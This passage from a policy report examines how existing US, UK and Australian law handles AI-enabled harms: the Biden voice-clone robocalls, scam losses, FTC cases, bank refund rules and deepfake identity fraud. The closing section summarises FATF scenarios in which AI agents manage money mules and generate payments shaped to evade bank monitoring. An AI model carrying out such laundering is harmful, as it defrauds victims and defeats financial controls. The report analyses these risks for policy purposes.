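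The defence didn't dispute what Kramer had done, but questioned whether the primary was a real election and whether Biden was a candidate in it. The Democratic National Committee, which runs the party's nominating process, had moved New Hampshire out of its traditional early place in the calendar, but the state voted early anyway. Biden did not put his name on the ballot and won through write-in votes. According to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025), Kramer argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll, so the voter suppression law did not apply. On whether he had impersonated a candidate, his lawyers argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate.

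Kramer's intent was also in dispute. He testified that he meant the calls as a warning about AI, and that he wasn't trying to influence an election because he didn't consider the primary a real one, according to Newsday's *Consultant on trial for AI-generated robocalls mimicking Biden*. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the judge ruled that the state had held the primary legally but let jurors consider the party's actions and Kramer's intent.

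A not-guilty verdict comes without reasons, so we can't know which defence argument succeeded. But a human impressionist who recorded the same script could have made all the same arguments. The acquittal is therefore poor evidence that criminal law fails when AI is used. It is also poor evidence for an AI-specific offence, because a ban on cloning a candidate's voice would have faced the same dispute over whether Biden was a candidate.

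The FCC had an easier task because the caller-ID law doesn't depend on the kind of vote taking place. Kramer's intent to have angry strangers call Sullivan was enough. The commissioners also ruled on written evidence, which Kramer had not answered, whereas prosecutors had to convince a jury beyond a reasonable doubt.

### The voters' lawsuit

Three voters who had received the call and the League of Women Voters, a civic group, sued Kramer and the three companies in federal court in March 2024. They relied on the 1991 robocall law, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and two provisions of New Hampshire election law.

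The Voting Rights Act claim required the most interpretation. The act forbids attempts to intimidate, threaten or coerce people for voting. Life and Voice Broadcasting argued that the call was at most misinformation, and that all three voters had realised it was fake and voted anyway. The court refused to dismiss the claim. It read "save your vote" as a threat that anyone who voted in the primary would lose their vote in November or have it count for less, and held that the act covers even clumsy attempts at intimidation.

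New Hampshire law already had two provisions that fit the conduct better than the charges the jury rejected. One requires recorded political messages to identify who is behind them, and the other forbids knowingly misrepresenting where a political call comes from. Neither depends on whether the primary was a real election.

The companies settled, and Kramer never appeared. In October 2025 a magistrate judge recommended a default judgment, which a court can enter when a defendant fails to respond. The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) explains that Kramer's acquittal did not prevent a judgment against him, because a civil claim only has to be more likely true than not. It set damages at $2,500 for each voter and tripled them because Kramer had acted knowingly. The district judge adopted the recommendation on November 21, ordering Kramer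 to pay $22,500 in total and banning him from similar conduct nationwide.

The decision is a weak precedent, although a League official called it "critical". It was a default judgment, so the court accepted the plaintiffs' factual claims as true without testing them. The magistrate also assumed, without deciding, that private citizens can sue under this part of the Voting Rights Act, and other courts disagree about that.

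### The unpaid fine

When the FCC imposed its fine, its chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, warned anyone planning similar calls that "we will find you and you will pay". In November 2025 Kramer said he would not pay the three voters, and he had also refused to pay the FCC's $6 million fine, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. No news outlet appears to have reported a payment since, or a federal lawsuit to collect the fine.

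The FCC can do little about this alone, as a later Supreme Court ruling made clear. In June 2026, in a case brought by AT&T and Verizon, the Court upheld the agency's power to issue fines without a jury, but only because such a fine is not binding by itself. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explains that the duty to pay arises only after a fresh jury trial. Morgan Lewis' *Supreme Court Decision Elevates DOJ's Role in Future FCC Enforcement Actions* (2026) points out that the FCC has to rely on the Justice Department to bring that case.

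The $6 million fine is closer to an accusation than to a debt, because the government would have to prove its case from the beginning at trial to collect it. Kramer lost to the FCC and in the voters' lawsuit without putting up a defence, and won the one case he fought. He might do worse in a trial over the fine, since the argument about whether the primary was real would help him less and he has admitted choosing Sullivan's number on purpose.

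### Applying the five tests

The case is strongest on detection and attribution. Thousands of people heard the message, reporters covered it by Monday morning, and the false caller ID number belonged to someone with good reason to complain. When someone uses a cloned voice to rob one family, investigators have much less evidence, often only a single call that nobody recorded.

The telephone rules clearly applied to the robocalls, but the criminal charges may have failed because the conduct fell outside the definition of the offence. If so, the gap in coverage resulted from the unusual primary rather than from AI.

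The authorities had more success sanctioning Lingo, the company, than Kramer, who planned the calls. Lingo needed the FCC's goodwill to stay in business. Kramer may be unable or unwilling to pay.

The results on speed are mixed.

| Date | Event | Days after the calls |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2024 | New Hampshire votes | 2 |
| February 6, 2024 | FCC orders Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls | 16 |
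| February 8, 2024 | FCC rules on AI voices | 18 |
| May 23, 2024 | FCC proposes fines; state announces charges | 123 |
| August 21, 2024 | Lingo settles | 213 |
| September 26, 2024 | FCC fines Kramer | 249 |
| June 13, 2025 | Jury acquits Kramer | 509 |
| November 21, 2025 | Court orders Kramer to pay three voters | 670 |

Every legal step came after the vote. Publicity helped before it. Sullivan spent Sunday evening and all of Monday correcting the message, and the White House said on Monday that the call was fake. The quickest legal measure was the order to Lingo. The FCC told other carriers they could block all of Lingo's traffic if it did not deal with the illegal calls within 48 hours. This threatened Lingo's whole business without a trial, but it could only prevent later calls.

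Supporters of the normal-mechanisms argument can fairly cite this case. Within three weeks, officials using laws from 1991 and 2009 had traced the calls, ordered the carrier to stop and settled how the robocall law applied to cloned voices. Congress did not have to pass a new law. Critics can reply that the case was very easy to investigate. Kramer lived in the United States, paid other people to do the work, left a trail of emails and sent the calls through companies that had to answer subpoenas.

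The critics explain better why the tracing worked. Even with those advantages, nobody seems to have made Kramer pay. A caller abroad would still have needed an American carrier to reach New Hampshire landlines, so investigators could probably have found where the calls entered the network, though perhaps not who sent them. If Kramer had posted the same recording on social media, there would have been no carrier to question and no false caller ID. The robocall law, the caller-ID law and the state's ban on misrepresenting the origin of a call would not have applied.

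## Mass consumer scams and who pays for them

The New Hampshire calls had one organiser, who lived in the United States, and people complained about them within hours. Consumer scams are much harder for the authorities to deal with because they have millions of victims a year, many offenders are abroad, and most victims never tell a federal agency. The conduct is almost always illegal, so the main questions are whether agencies can enforce the law fast enough and whether AI has made that harder.

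### Counting the losses

The US government has no single figure for scam losses. One widely quoted total, $20.877 billion for 2025, comes from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). It covers losses from every kind of internet crime that people and companies report on the center's website, including $3 billion from business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments, and $435 million from data breaches. About 453,000 of the 1,008,597 complaints concerned fraud, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*.

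Consumers also reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, in 3 million reports to an FTC database. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), a statement to Congress, explains that the database also collects reports from nearly 180 other sources, including the FBI's centre. Adding the two totals would therefore count some losses twice.

Neither total includes victims who never complain. Gallup reached some of these victims for *United States of Scams* (2026) by surveying a representative sample of 5,173 adults in January and February 2026. In the survey, 5.8% said they had personally lost money to a scam in 2025. Gallup applied that share to the adult population of 267 million and estimated that about 15 million people lost $68 billion, an average of $4,371 each.

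The estimate is rough because a few very large losses pull up the average. The median loss was only $500, and the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from $33 billion to $114 billion. Gallup also asked each household only about its costliest scam, and it excluded identity theft and card fraud unless someone had tricked the victim directly. JPMorganChase, Meta and AT&T helped fund the survey. All three have an interest in who pays for scams, but Gallup published its questions and calculation.

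Other estimates start from complaints and scale them up. The FTC calculated that fraud could have cost consumers as much as $195.9 billion in 2024. These estimates depend heavily on the assumed reporting rate. A study the FTC cites found that 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or to the Better Business Bureau, a private complaints organisation. At that rate, each reported dollar would represent about $21 in actual losses. But Gallup found that 20% of scams costing $2,000 or more are reported to a federal agency, compared with 3% of those costing under $125. Because large losses make up most of the money lost, applying one low reporting rate to every dollar would overstate the total.

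### How much of it involves AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center gave AI its own section for the first time in its 2025 report. It counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, which were 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. Figures in SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) show that the share varies a good deal between crimes.

| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses where the victim mentioned AI | Share |
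|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,648 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.6% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | $3,046 million | $30 million | 1.0% |

Complaints that mentioned AI involved average losses of about $40,000, roughly double the average for all complaints. This doesn't show that AI doubles what a scammer can take, because about 70% of the money lost in the AI-related complaints came from investment fraud, where losses tend to be large anyway. Distress scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble, accounted for little more than $5 million.

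Gallup's figure for AI is higher, with 12% of victims in its survey saying the scam had included AI or a deepfake. Part of the difference arises because Gallup asked every victim about AI, whereas people filing a complaint with the FBI had to bring it up themselves. If the same 12% applies to the 15 million people scammed personally, about 1.8 million Americans believed that AI had played a part, roughly 80 for every FBI complaint that mentioned it. However, the 12% comes from a subsample of only 472 people, who judged for themselves whether AI was involved.

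Victims are badly placed to judge whether a scam used AI. They may notice that a video of a celebrity looks wrong, but AI can also translate a message, draft a script or build a fake shop without leaving visible signs. In 40% of the scams in Gallup's survey, a website collected the victim's financial or personal details, and a website looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote the code. Victims can also wrongly blame AI for an ordinary impersonator or an edited photograph. Undercounting is probably the bigger problem, though, and the FBI said its figure could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

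The scam compounds of Southeast Asia show how large the undercount might be. Workers there told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT every day. SecureWorld attributes most cryptocurrency investment fraud to such criminal groups, and Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to this fraud in 2025, about a third of all losses reported to the FBI. If those groups all used AI at least for translation, AI was involved in several times more than the 4.3% of losses where victims noticed it. But many of those victims might have lost as much to a scammer using a human translator.

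The Consumer Federation of America estimated the true cost of online crime in 2025 at $148.2 billion, and of AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, and the federation seems to have scaled them up by the same factor to allow for unreported crime. That leaves AI's share of the total at 4.3% and makes no allowance for victims who reported a scam without realising that AI was involved.

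### What AI has added

To judge whether AI has overwhelmed existing controls, we would need to know how much less people would have lost without it. Nobody has measured that directly, but the trend in complaints offers some evidence. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 288,000 complaints in 2015 and more than a million in 2025, according to ASIS International. It had already received almost 792,000 in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

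The FTC's figures imply that consumers reported losing about $3 billion to fraud in 2020. Annual reported losses roughly tripled to nearly $9 billion by 2022, with almost all of that growth coming before ChatGPT's release in late November 2022. Over the next three years, they grew by about three-quarters. If AI had been the main cause, growth should have sped up after 2022, but it slowed.

This evidence can't rule out a large effect. The pandemic pushed people online in 2020 and cryptocurrency boomed in 2021, so without AI, growth might have slowed much more after 2022. The effect could also be recent. The FBI's total rose 26% in 2025, according to AARP, and AI models were far more capable by then than in 2023.

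The pattern of losses also doesn't fit very well with the theory that AI makes scams cheaper to attempt. If AI made small hauls worth pursuing, the typical loss should fall. The FTC instead attributes the growth largely to a sharp increase in people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. That is consistent with scammers getting better at long investment frauds, or finding it easier to take large sums in cryptocurrency. However, a wave of small scams would be very slow to appear in complaint data, because victims who lose less than $125 almost never tell a federal agency. A scammer who used AI to cheat a million people out of $20 each would hardly affect the totals. Gallup could detect that kind of change by repeating its survey every year with the same questions.

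### Who hears about a scam

In Gallup's survey, 79% of victims reported the scam to at least one organisation, usually a company that could return their money. Victims reported 55% of the scams to banks, 25% to payment apps, 18% to state or local police, and only 13% to the FTC or federal law enforcement.

Among victims who didn't report the scam, three-quarters thought a report wouldn't get their money back, 64% thought it wouldn't stop future scams, and 58% were unsure where to go. One woman who had fallen for a fake "secret shopper" job told Gallup that she feared prosecution for her part in it. Of those who did report, 53% were dissatisfied with the outcome and 30% were satisfied.

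This weakness is older than generative AI. *Consumer Protection* (Bagdoyan, 2026), testimony to Congress, cites a 2015 justice department estimate that 15% of fraud victims reported the crime to law enforcement. The estimate isn't directly comparable with Gallup's 13%, but it suggests that investigators were already unaware of most fraud.

Underreporting also makes it harder to identify who is behind a scam. An investigator has little reason to open a case over one $300 loss, but a hundred complaints naming the same account or phone number could reveal a large operation. At Gallup's rate, 13 of a hundred victims would tell a federal agency. Far more would tell their banks, but Gallup notes that reports to banks and payment apps usually don't reach the national databases police use to find patterns.

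Prompt reports can save a lot of money. A team at the FBI's centre asks banks to freeze a transfer before the money moves on. In 2024 it did this for 2,651 incidents and froze $469 million of the $651.5 million at stake, or 72%. The incidents it handled made up only about 4% of the losses reported to the centre that year, partly because a report has to arrive before the money is gone.

In Operation Level Up, the FBI also identifies and contacts people in the middle of a cryptocurrency investment scam. It notified 3,780 people in 2025, 78% of whom did not know they were being scammed, and estimates that this prevented $225.8 million in losses. Supporters of existing enforcement can cite the operation as evidence that an agency can act faster without a new law, but the prevented losses equal only about 3% of what Americans reported losing to this kind of scam in 2025.

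### Thirteen agencies without a plan

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed officials at 13 agencies that deal with scams. None knew of a government-wide strategy, and GAO couldn't find one. Each agency worked mostly on its own, although some shared complaints and ran campaigns together. In April 2025 GAO made 16 recommendations to the FBI, the FTC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), including a national strategy led by the FBI, a common definition of a scam and a single estimate of losses.

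The agencies accepted some of GAO's recommendations. The FBI agreed to lead a strategy and in October 2025 described what it would need, including a working group of several agencies, changes in the law and more money. It rejected the common definition because each agency works under different statutes and it can't force the others to agree. It also refused to produce a national estimate, arguing that agents should spend their time disrupting criminal networks. The FTC neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations addressed to it, but objected that the definition GAO favoured, written by a Federal Reserve working group, didn't match the FTC's legal responsibilities. The CFPB said it would watch what the others did first.

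The dispute over definitions affects whether anyone can tell if enforcement works. The FBI's complaint form has no box for reporting a scam, so analysts have to identify scams from what victims write. At GAO's request, the FBI estimated that it received about 589,000 scam complaints in 2023. The figure of 453,000 fraud complaints for 2025 is lower, even though total complaints and losses both rose in between, probably because the two figures count different things. Without a consistent count of offences, nobody can calculate an offender's chance of punishment or tell whether it is falling.

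In March 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens* (2026), that sets up a cell in the National Coordination Center to coordinate federal work against foreign criminal organisations that defraud Americans. Consumer Finance Monitor, in *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Cybercrime, Fraud and Foreign Scam Centers* (2026), welcomed it as the central coordination that an expert task force had called for. Less than three weeks later, Bagdoyan, a GAO director, testified that the agencies still had no government-wide strategy to guide them and had not said when their planned changes would begin. A coordinating cell could help investigators avoid duplicating work, but it would not by itself get more victims to report scams.

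The FTC can bring only a limited number of cases. In the 2025 fiscal year it took 40 enforcement actions over fraud and related practices, about one for every 75,000 fraud reports. That ratio understates the agency's reach, because one case can cover thousands of victims. One of the 40 concerned an investment-training business that had allegedly taken more than $1 billion. The agency also obtained $1.8 billion that year for people harmed by deceptive and unfair practices of all kinds.

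Foreign scammers are harder to stop. The FTC brings civil cases, which it acknowledges won't always deter people who are willing to commit crimes. Collecting evidence abroad can require hiring foreign lawyers and asking a court there for help, and many countries refuse to enforce civil penalties. The FTC therefore focuses on American companies and infrastructure that foreign scammers rely on. Last year it settled for $5 million with Paddle, a British payment processor with an American subsidiary, which had allegedly collected card payments for tech-support scammers in Cyprus. As with Lingo in New Hampshire, the authorities had more power over the intermediary than over the person behind the fraud.

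### Operation AI Comply

The FTC's main campaign against deception involving AI, Operation AI Comply, pursued much easier targets. The agency announced five cases in September 2024. EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024) lists the targets as DoNotPay, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, FBA Machine and Rytr.

Four of the cases ended in sanctions that have lasted. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human one. The company had to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, according to the FTC. Ascend Ecom promised customers passive income from AI tools and allegedly cost them at least $25 million. Its operators agreed to be banned from selling business opportunities and to hand over assets, the FTC announced. The owner of FBA Machine accepted a similar ban and forfeiture,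 as MyChesCo's *FTC Shuts Down Online Storefront Scheme, Secures Ban and Asset Forfeiture* reported. *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* (Werner, 2024, updated 2025) records a ban for Ecommerce Empire Builders too.

These cases show that existing law covers lies about AI. They show little about scams carried out with AI, because all four companies used AI as a selling point. Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr* notes that FTC staff described three of the five as "oldies but not-so-goodies", meaning familiar business-opportunity schemes. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Unveils Expanded Crackdown on AI Abuses* (2024) also describes four of the five as routine. The companies advertised publicly and had named owners within reach of an American court, so the schemes were easy to detect and attribute.

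Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that could generate customer reviews. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had produced hundreds or thousands of reviews, and that Rytr had given them the means to deceive shoppers. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 the commission ordered it to stop offering any service for writing reviews. Two Republican commissioners dissented.

The FTC set the order aside on December 22, 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reported. By then Andrew Ferguson, one of the dissenters, was chairman. The reversal came after the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the agency to review past orders that burden AI innovation. But the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* also gives legal reasons. It says a supplier can be liable for a customer's deception in at least three situations: when it provides deceptive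 marketing material, when its product is inherently deceptive, or when it knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to deceive. The commission found that the complaint against Rytr described none of these situations. The tool could help an honest customer draft a review, and the complaint did not allege that anyone had published a false one.

The legal reasoning is stronger than the political background might suggest. A company that makes a general tool usually isn't responsible for every fraud committed with it, and Ferguson's dissent pointed out that the theory used against Rytr would also make pencil and printer manufacturers liable. But Rytr, unlike a pencil maker, had records of which customers had generated thousands of reviews. A company with that information may be better able to stop abuse than any investigator. Under the commission's current reading, it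 becomes liable once it has reason to know about the deception, which may give it a motive to avoid checking closely how customers use its tool.

No court has ruled on whether supplying a tool that can write fake reviews is illegal, because Rytr settled the first time and consented to the reversal. One FTC majority imposed a ban, and the next found no violation under the same statute and on the same facts. A scammer who posts fake reviews breaks the law on either reading, so only the supplier's liability is uncertain. That may be a gap in the law, but most problems in this field come from limited enforcement capacity.

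### Making British banks pay

Another way to deal with offenders whom the police can't reach is to change who bears the loss. GAO's *Consumer Protection* (2025) explains that American banks generally don't have to refund a payment the customer authorised, even if a fraudster tricked the customer into making it. In two-thirds of the scams in Gallup's survey, the victim recovered nothing. Poorer households suffered most, with 58% of those earning less than $80,000 a year calling the loss a moderate or severe financial hardship.

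Britain has moved most of this cost to banks and other payment companies. Many large banks signed a voluntary refund code in 2019, but some refunded victims much more often than others. Parliament then told the Payment Systems Regulator to make refunds compulsory. Since October 7, 2024, consumers tricked by fraudsters into making a bank transfer within Britain have been able to claim back up to £85,000. The company that sent the money normally has to refund the victim within five business days, and the company that received it bears half the cost.

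The victim doesn't have to identify the scammer or prove how the scam worked, so it makes no difference whether the scammer used AI. But the refund takes nothing from the scammer, so the policy reduces fraud only if the prospect of paying makes banks stop more transfers.

In an invented example, a bank flags 1,000 payments of £1,000 each, of which 50 are scams. Phoning every customer, at £10 a call, would cost £10,000 and stop half the scams, saving £25,000. A bank that never refunds anyone would be spending £10,000 to save only its customers' money. Under the British rule, which splits refunds equally between the sending and receiving banks, the sending bank would save £12,500 of its own money, more than the calls cost. But at £15 a call, the sending bank would lose money by making the calls, even though they would still save more than they cost overall.

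One benefit of the split is that the receiving bank now has a reason to care whose account the money enters. Before, a bank that let a criminal open an account seldom paid for the victim's loss. Criminals need such accounts to move stolen money, which limits how much fraud can grow, so pressure on receiving banks may matter as much as warnings to customers.

Banks objected that guaranteed refunds would make customers careless. The rule limits this risk somewhat by letting banks deduct up to £100 from a claim and refuse customers who were grossly negligent, for example by ignoring a specific warning. Neither exception applies to people whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves. It also seems unlikely that many people would be less careful because they might get a refund later. Gallup found that 73% of people in affected households felt worse mentally afterwards, and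 even among those who recovered all their money, almost four in ten reported moderate or severe hardship. Customers could also invent a scam to claim a refund, but banks can refuse those claims if they can prove it.

The early results are good for victims but less clear for prevention. The regulator reported that companies returned 86% of the money lost in cases the rule covered during its first three months. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, recorded fewer scams of this type in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, whereas widespread carelessness would have produced more. But total losses rose. Neither change can be attributed to refunds alone, because other rules changed at almost the same time. Since the end of October 2024, for instance, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days, time that the FBI's freezing team rarely has.

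Cost was the objection that changed the policy most. A few large claims could ruin a small payment company, and shortly before the rule took effect the regulator cut the maximum refund from a planned £415,000 to £85,000. Checks also delay honest payments along with fraudulent ones, and banks can pass their costs on to all customers through higher fees. Spreading the cost this way is a form of insurance, which is easier to defend if it also reduces fraud than if it only covers the losses.

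Scammers can also switch to payments that the British rule doesn't cover. It excludes transfers abroad, and it usually doesn't cover people who buy cryptocurrency in their own name and then send it to a scammer, because their bank transfer went to an account they controlled. This would be a serious limitation in the United States. The Consumer Federation of America calculated that $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, more than half, involved cryptocurrency. An American copy of the rule might do a lot for people who lose $500 through a payment app, if it covered those apps, but much less for people who lose their savings in a fake investment.

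### Australia's duties for platforms and phone companies

British banks also complain that they pay for scams that begin on other companies' services. American data support the complaint. Of the ways consumers told the FTC a scammer had first reached them, social media accounted for the largest losses, over $2 billion in the 2025 fiscal year. Under the British rule, a social network that earns money from a scammer's advertisement doesn't have to contribute to the refund.

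Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, covers more of the kinds of companies that scams pass through. The government intends to start with banks, phone companies and digital platforms. Companies in each industry it designates must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. Regulators can seek fines of more than A$50 million for serious breaches, and industry codes will set out more detailed duties. The "reasonable steps" standard can become more demanding as scammers' methods change, so parliament doesn't have to list each new use of AI.

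Unlike British customers, Australian victims have no general right to a refund. A company owes compensation only if it failed in its duties, and several companies may share the cost. This rule protects a bank that did everything it reasonably could, and it gives platforms a reason to check who is advertising. But it also puts victims in a weaker position, because they may have no idea what a phone company knew about a number or why a platform approved an advertisement. An ombudsman-style complaints service will deal with these disputes, but refunds will usually take longer when they depend on finding fault.

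Both countries concluded that ordinary fraud law wasn't enough to deal with scams, and each wrote a new law. Neither law depends on whether the scammer used AI. A refund or a duty to screen advertisements works the same way whether the scam is run by a trafficked worker with a script or by a language model. The laws are therefore evidence against waiting for police and prosecutors to solve the problem, but they give little support to AI-specific rules.

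The framework is too new to explain Australia's results so far, but the country had already opened a National Anti-Scam Centre in July 2023, which brings together government, police and companies to share information and disrupt scams. Bagdoyan told Congress that reported losses fell 13.1% from 2022 to 2023, and the Australian government credits the centre. The centre existed for only half of 2023, so it can't account for the whole decline. Reported losses fell again in 2024, by about a quarter, although losses reported to the government's Scamwatch service rose in early 2025.

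Over the same two years, reported fraud losses in the United States rose from nearly $9 billion to more than $12 billion. Scammers targeting either country could use the same AI models. The comparison is imperfect because the two governments collect reports differently and Australia started from an unusually bad year. Even so, the comparison is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI made rising losses unavoidable in those years.

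## Deepfakes, bank identity checks and money laundering

After a scam, the scammer has to move the money somewhere safe. The main control at that point is anti-money-laundering law, which requires banks to check their customers and watch for payments that disguise the proceeds of crime. Much of this law applies before harm occurs, so enforcement doesn't have to wait for a victim to complain. But it relies heavily on recognising people by a document, a face or a voice, all of which AI can now imitate cheaply.

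### From the first identity check to confiscation

Most countries follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, so the process is similar in most places.

1. **Identity check.** A new customer shows the bank a passport or driving licence. Many banks accept a photograph of the document, sometimes with a selfie or short video. This step assumes that documents, faces and voices are hard to fake.
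2. **Transaction monitoring.** Software compares payments with what the bank expects from that kind of customer and raises an alert when something looks odd. Staff then review the alerts. This assumes that laundering looks different from ordinary business, and that there are few enough alerts for people to examine properly.
3. **Suspicious-activity report.** If staff can't explain the activity, the bank reports it to a government financial intelligence unit. In the United States this is the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). An American bank normally has 30 days to file, and filing a report does not in itself stop a payment.
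4. **Investigation.** Police combine reports with bank records to find out who controlled the accounts. This assumes that the name on an account leads to a real person.
5. **Confiscation.** A court freezes the money and, usually after a conviction, takes it. Faking a face doesn't affect this step directly, but the authorities have to find the money while it is still within reach.

A failed identity check lets a criminal open an account, and it later leaves an investigator who correctly traces a payment to that account with the name of someone who doesn't exist.

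### Customers who don't exist

FinCEN (2024) warned banks that it had seen more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023. Criminals had used AI to alter or create photographs for identity documents, sometimes adding stolen personal details. Some had opened accounts this way and used them to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds.

Banks often discovered the fakes only when they looked at the application again. For example, an image search might show that the customer's photograph came from an online gallery of AI-generated faces. Banks noticed other accounts because of their behaviour, such as sending money abroad as soon as it arrived. Monitoring can catch an account that passed the identity check, but the account may already have moved stolen money by then. The evidence comes from banks' own reports, so it covers only the fakes that somebody noticed.

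In November 2024, FinCEN recommended live checks, in which the customer responds to prompts on audio or video. It acknowledged that criminals can generate synthetic responses, but said these might contain inconsistencies. Such inconsistencies have probably become harder to spot since then.

Selling fake identity documents is illegal whether or not they are made with AI. In February 2026 the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, announced in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* that a Ukrainian man had admitted running a website that produced more than 10,000 digital fake IDs. Customers could choose documents from all 50 American states and about 56 other countries, and buy them in packages of up to 1,000. Prosecutors used an ordinary identity-document fraud offence, Romania extradited the man, and he agreed to forfeit $1.2 million. But the site had operated from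 about 2021 to 2024, and his conviction does not close any accounts that customers opened with the fake IDs.

Florêncio and Herley described how a shortage of money mules limited the number of stolen passwords that thieves could cash out. Fake customers could also ease that shortage, because a gang that can open accounts in invented names needs fewer recruits. But the accounts still have to avoid being flagged by monitoring, and a new account with no history attracts more suspicion than one a real person has used for years.

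In a small early case, Hong Kong police arrested nine people in August 2023 on suspicion of using stolen identities and face-swapping software to apply for online loans. The loans totaled HK$200,000 (about $26,000) over some ten months, according to *LCQ9*, a written answer the Hong Kong government gave legislators in June 2024.

### The fraud on Arup

The same answer describes a much larger fraud without naming the victim, which Fortune (2024) identified as Arup, a British engineering and design firm. In January 2024, an employee in its Hong Kong office received a message about a confidential transaction that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Fraudsters had faked all of them from public recordings. The employee then sent HK$200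 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers.

The bank's identity check on the payer could not have detected the fraud, because the employee and the company were both genuine. The deepfake got past an informal check inside Arup, the employee's knowledge of how these colleagues looked and sounded. Business email compromise had worked for years without video. As with those frauds, a call to head office on a known number would have exposed this one.

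The money from the Arup fraud went to five local accounts, so the identity checks on the account holders mattered more. Police have not explained publicly how the fraudsters got control of the accounts. The law firm Saunders reports that Hong Kong police arrested eight people in April 2025 over related deepfake schemes that used lost identity cards to open accounts. If the Arup accounts were opened in a similar way, the weakness was partly an old one, since criminals used lost cards long before deepfakes.

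Transaction monitoring was more likely to catch the fraud. The transfers averaged about $1.7 million, which might not look unusual for a large engineering firm. But the five receiving accounts took in an average of $5 million each within days, which should look unusual unless they belonged to companies that regularly received large payments. The government's description of the case doesn't mention an alert from any of the banks.

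The first known report of the fraud came from the victim's side. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the employee made the transfers over a week, and the fraud came to light about a week later, when the employee contacted head office. All 15 transfers had gone through by the time police heard about it on January 29, Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported. Almost two years after the fraud, police had still not announced any arrests, according to Saunders.

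Some of the money may have been recovered. FATF's *Horizon Scan*, a December 2025 review of AI and financial crime, describes a $25 million fraud that used a faked video conference and says the authorities froze "a portion" of the funds. This is probably the Arup case, though FATF doesn't name the company and some details differ. The review doesn't give the amount frozen, which could be most of the money or very little.

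Other investigations have gone better. In October 2024 Hong Kong police, acting on intelligence, arrested 27 people and broke up a syndicate that used deepfakes in online dating to draw victims into cryptocurrency investments. The case involved more than HK$360 million (about US$46 million), according to the Hong Kong government's *LCQ21*.

American prosecutors announced a case in November 2026 that resembles Arup's more closely. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) reports that three people are charged with using AI to imitate chief executives and outside lawyers, and with tricking companies out of more than $129 million. The alleged victims include a Rhode Island bank, which lost about $2.7 million, and a British financial technology company, which lost $11.6 million. Police arrested the three in Spain and Britain, where they await extradition. None has been convicted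 in this case. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that one suspect had boasted of laundering $400 million.

If the charges are right, investigators identified who was behind a fraud that crossed several borders, which weakens the claim that AI makes such offenders impossible to catch. But they were slow. The alleged scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026, and the first arrest came four months after it ended.

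### What the Task Force expects from AI agents

FATF's scan grew out of a discussion with national authorities in June 2025. It doesn't name the countries or count cases, so it is better evidence of how these crimes work than of how common they are.

Its most instructive case involves a fake television report in which copies of real news presenters promoted shares in a fraudulent company. Reports from banks, cryptocurrency businesses and members of the public exposed the fraud, and the country's financial intelligence unit pieced the scheme together. Investigators traced the money to a central account and then to cryptocurrency wallets. Their efforts to identify the fraudsters stalled there because they depended on identity checks, and the fraudsters had also used deepfakes and synthetic identities to register the wallets.

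FATF also considers AI agents, systems that can carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. In one of its scenarios, agents recruit and manage money mules, spread small payments over hundreds of accounts and launder millions of dollars a month through gambling sites. Criminals could also train software on ordinary transactions, such as payrolls, to generate payments with the same statistical pattern. Monitoring systems would then find it much harder to tell these payments from legitimate ones. FATF says several of its scenarios draw on real cases, but it treats fully automated laundering as a potential risk.

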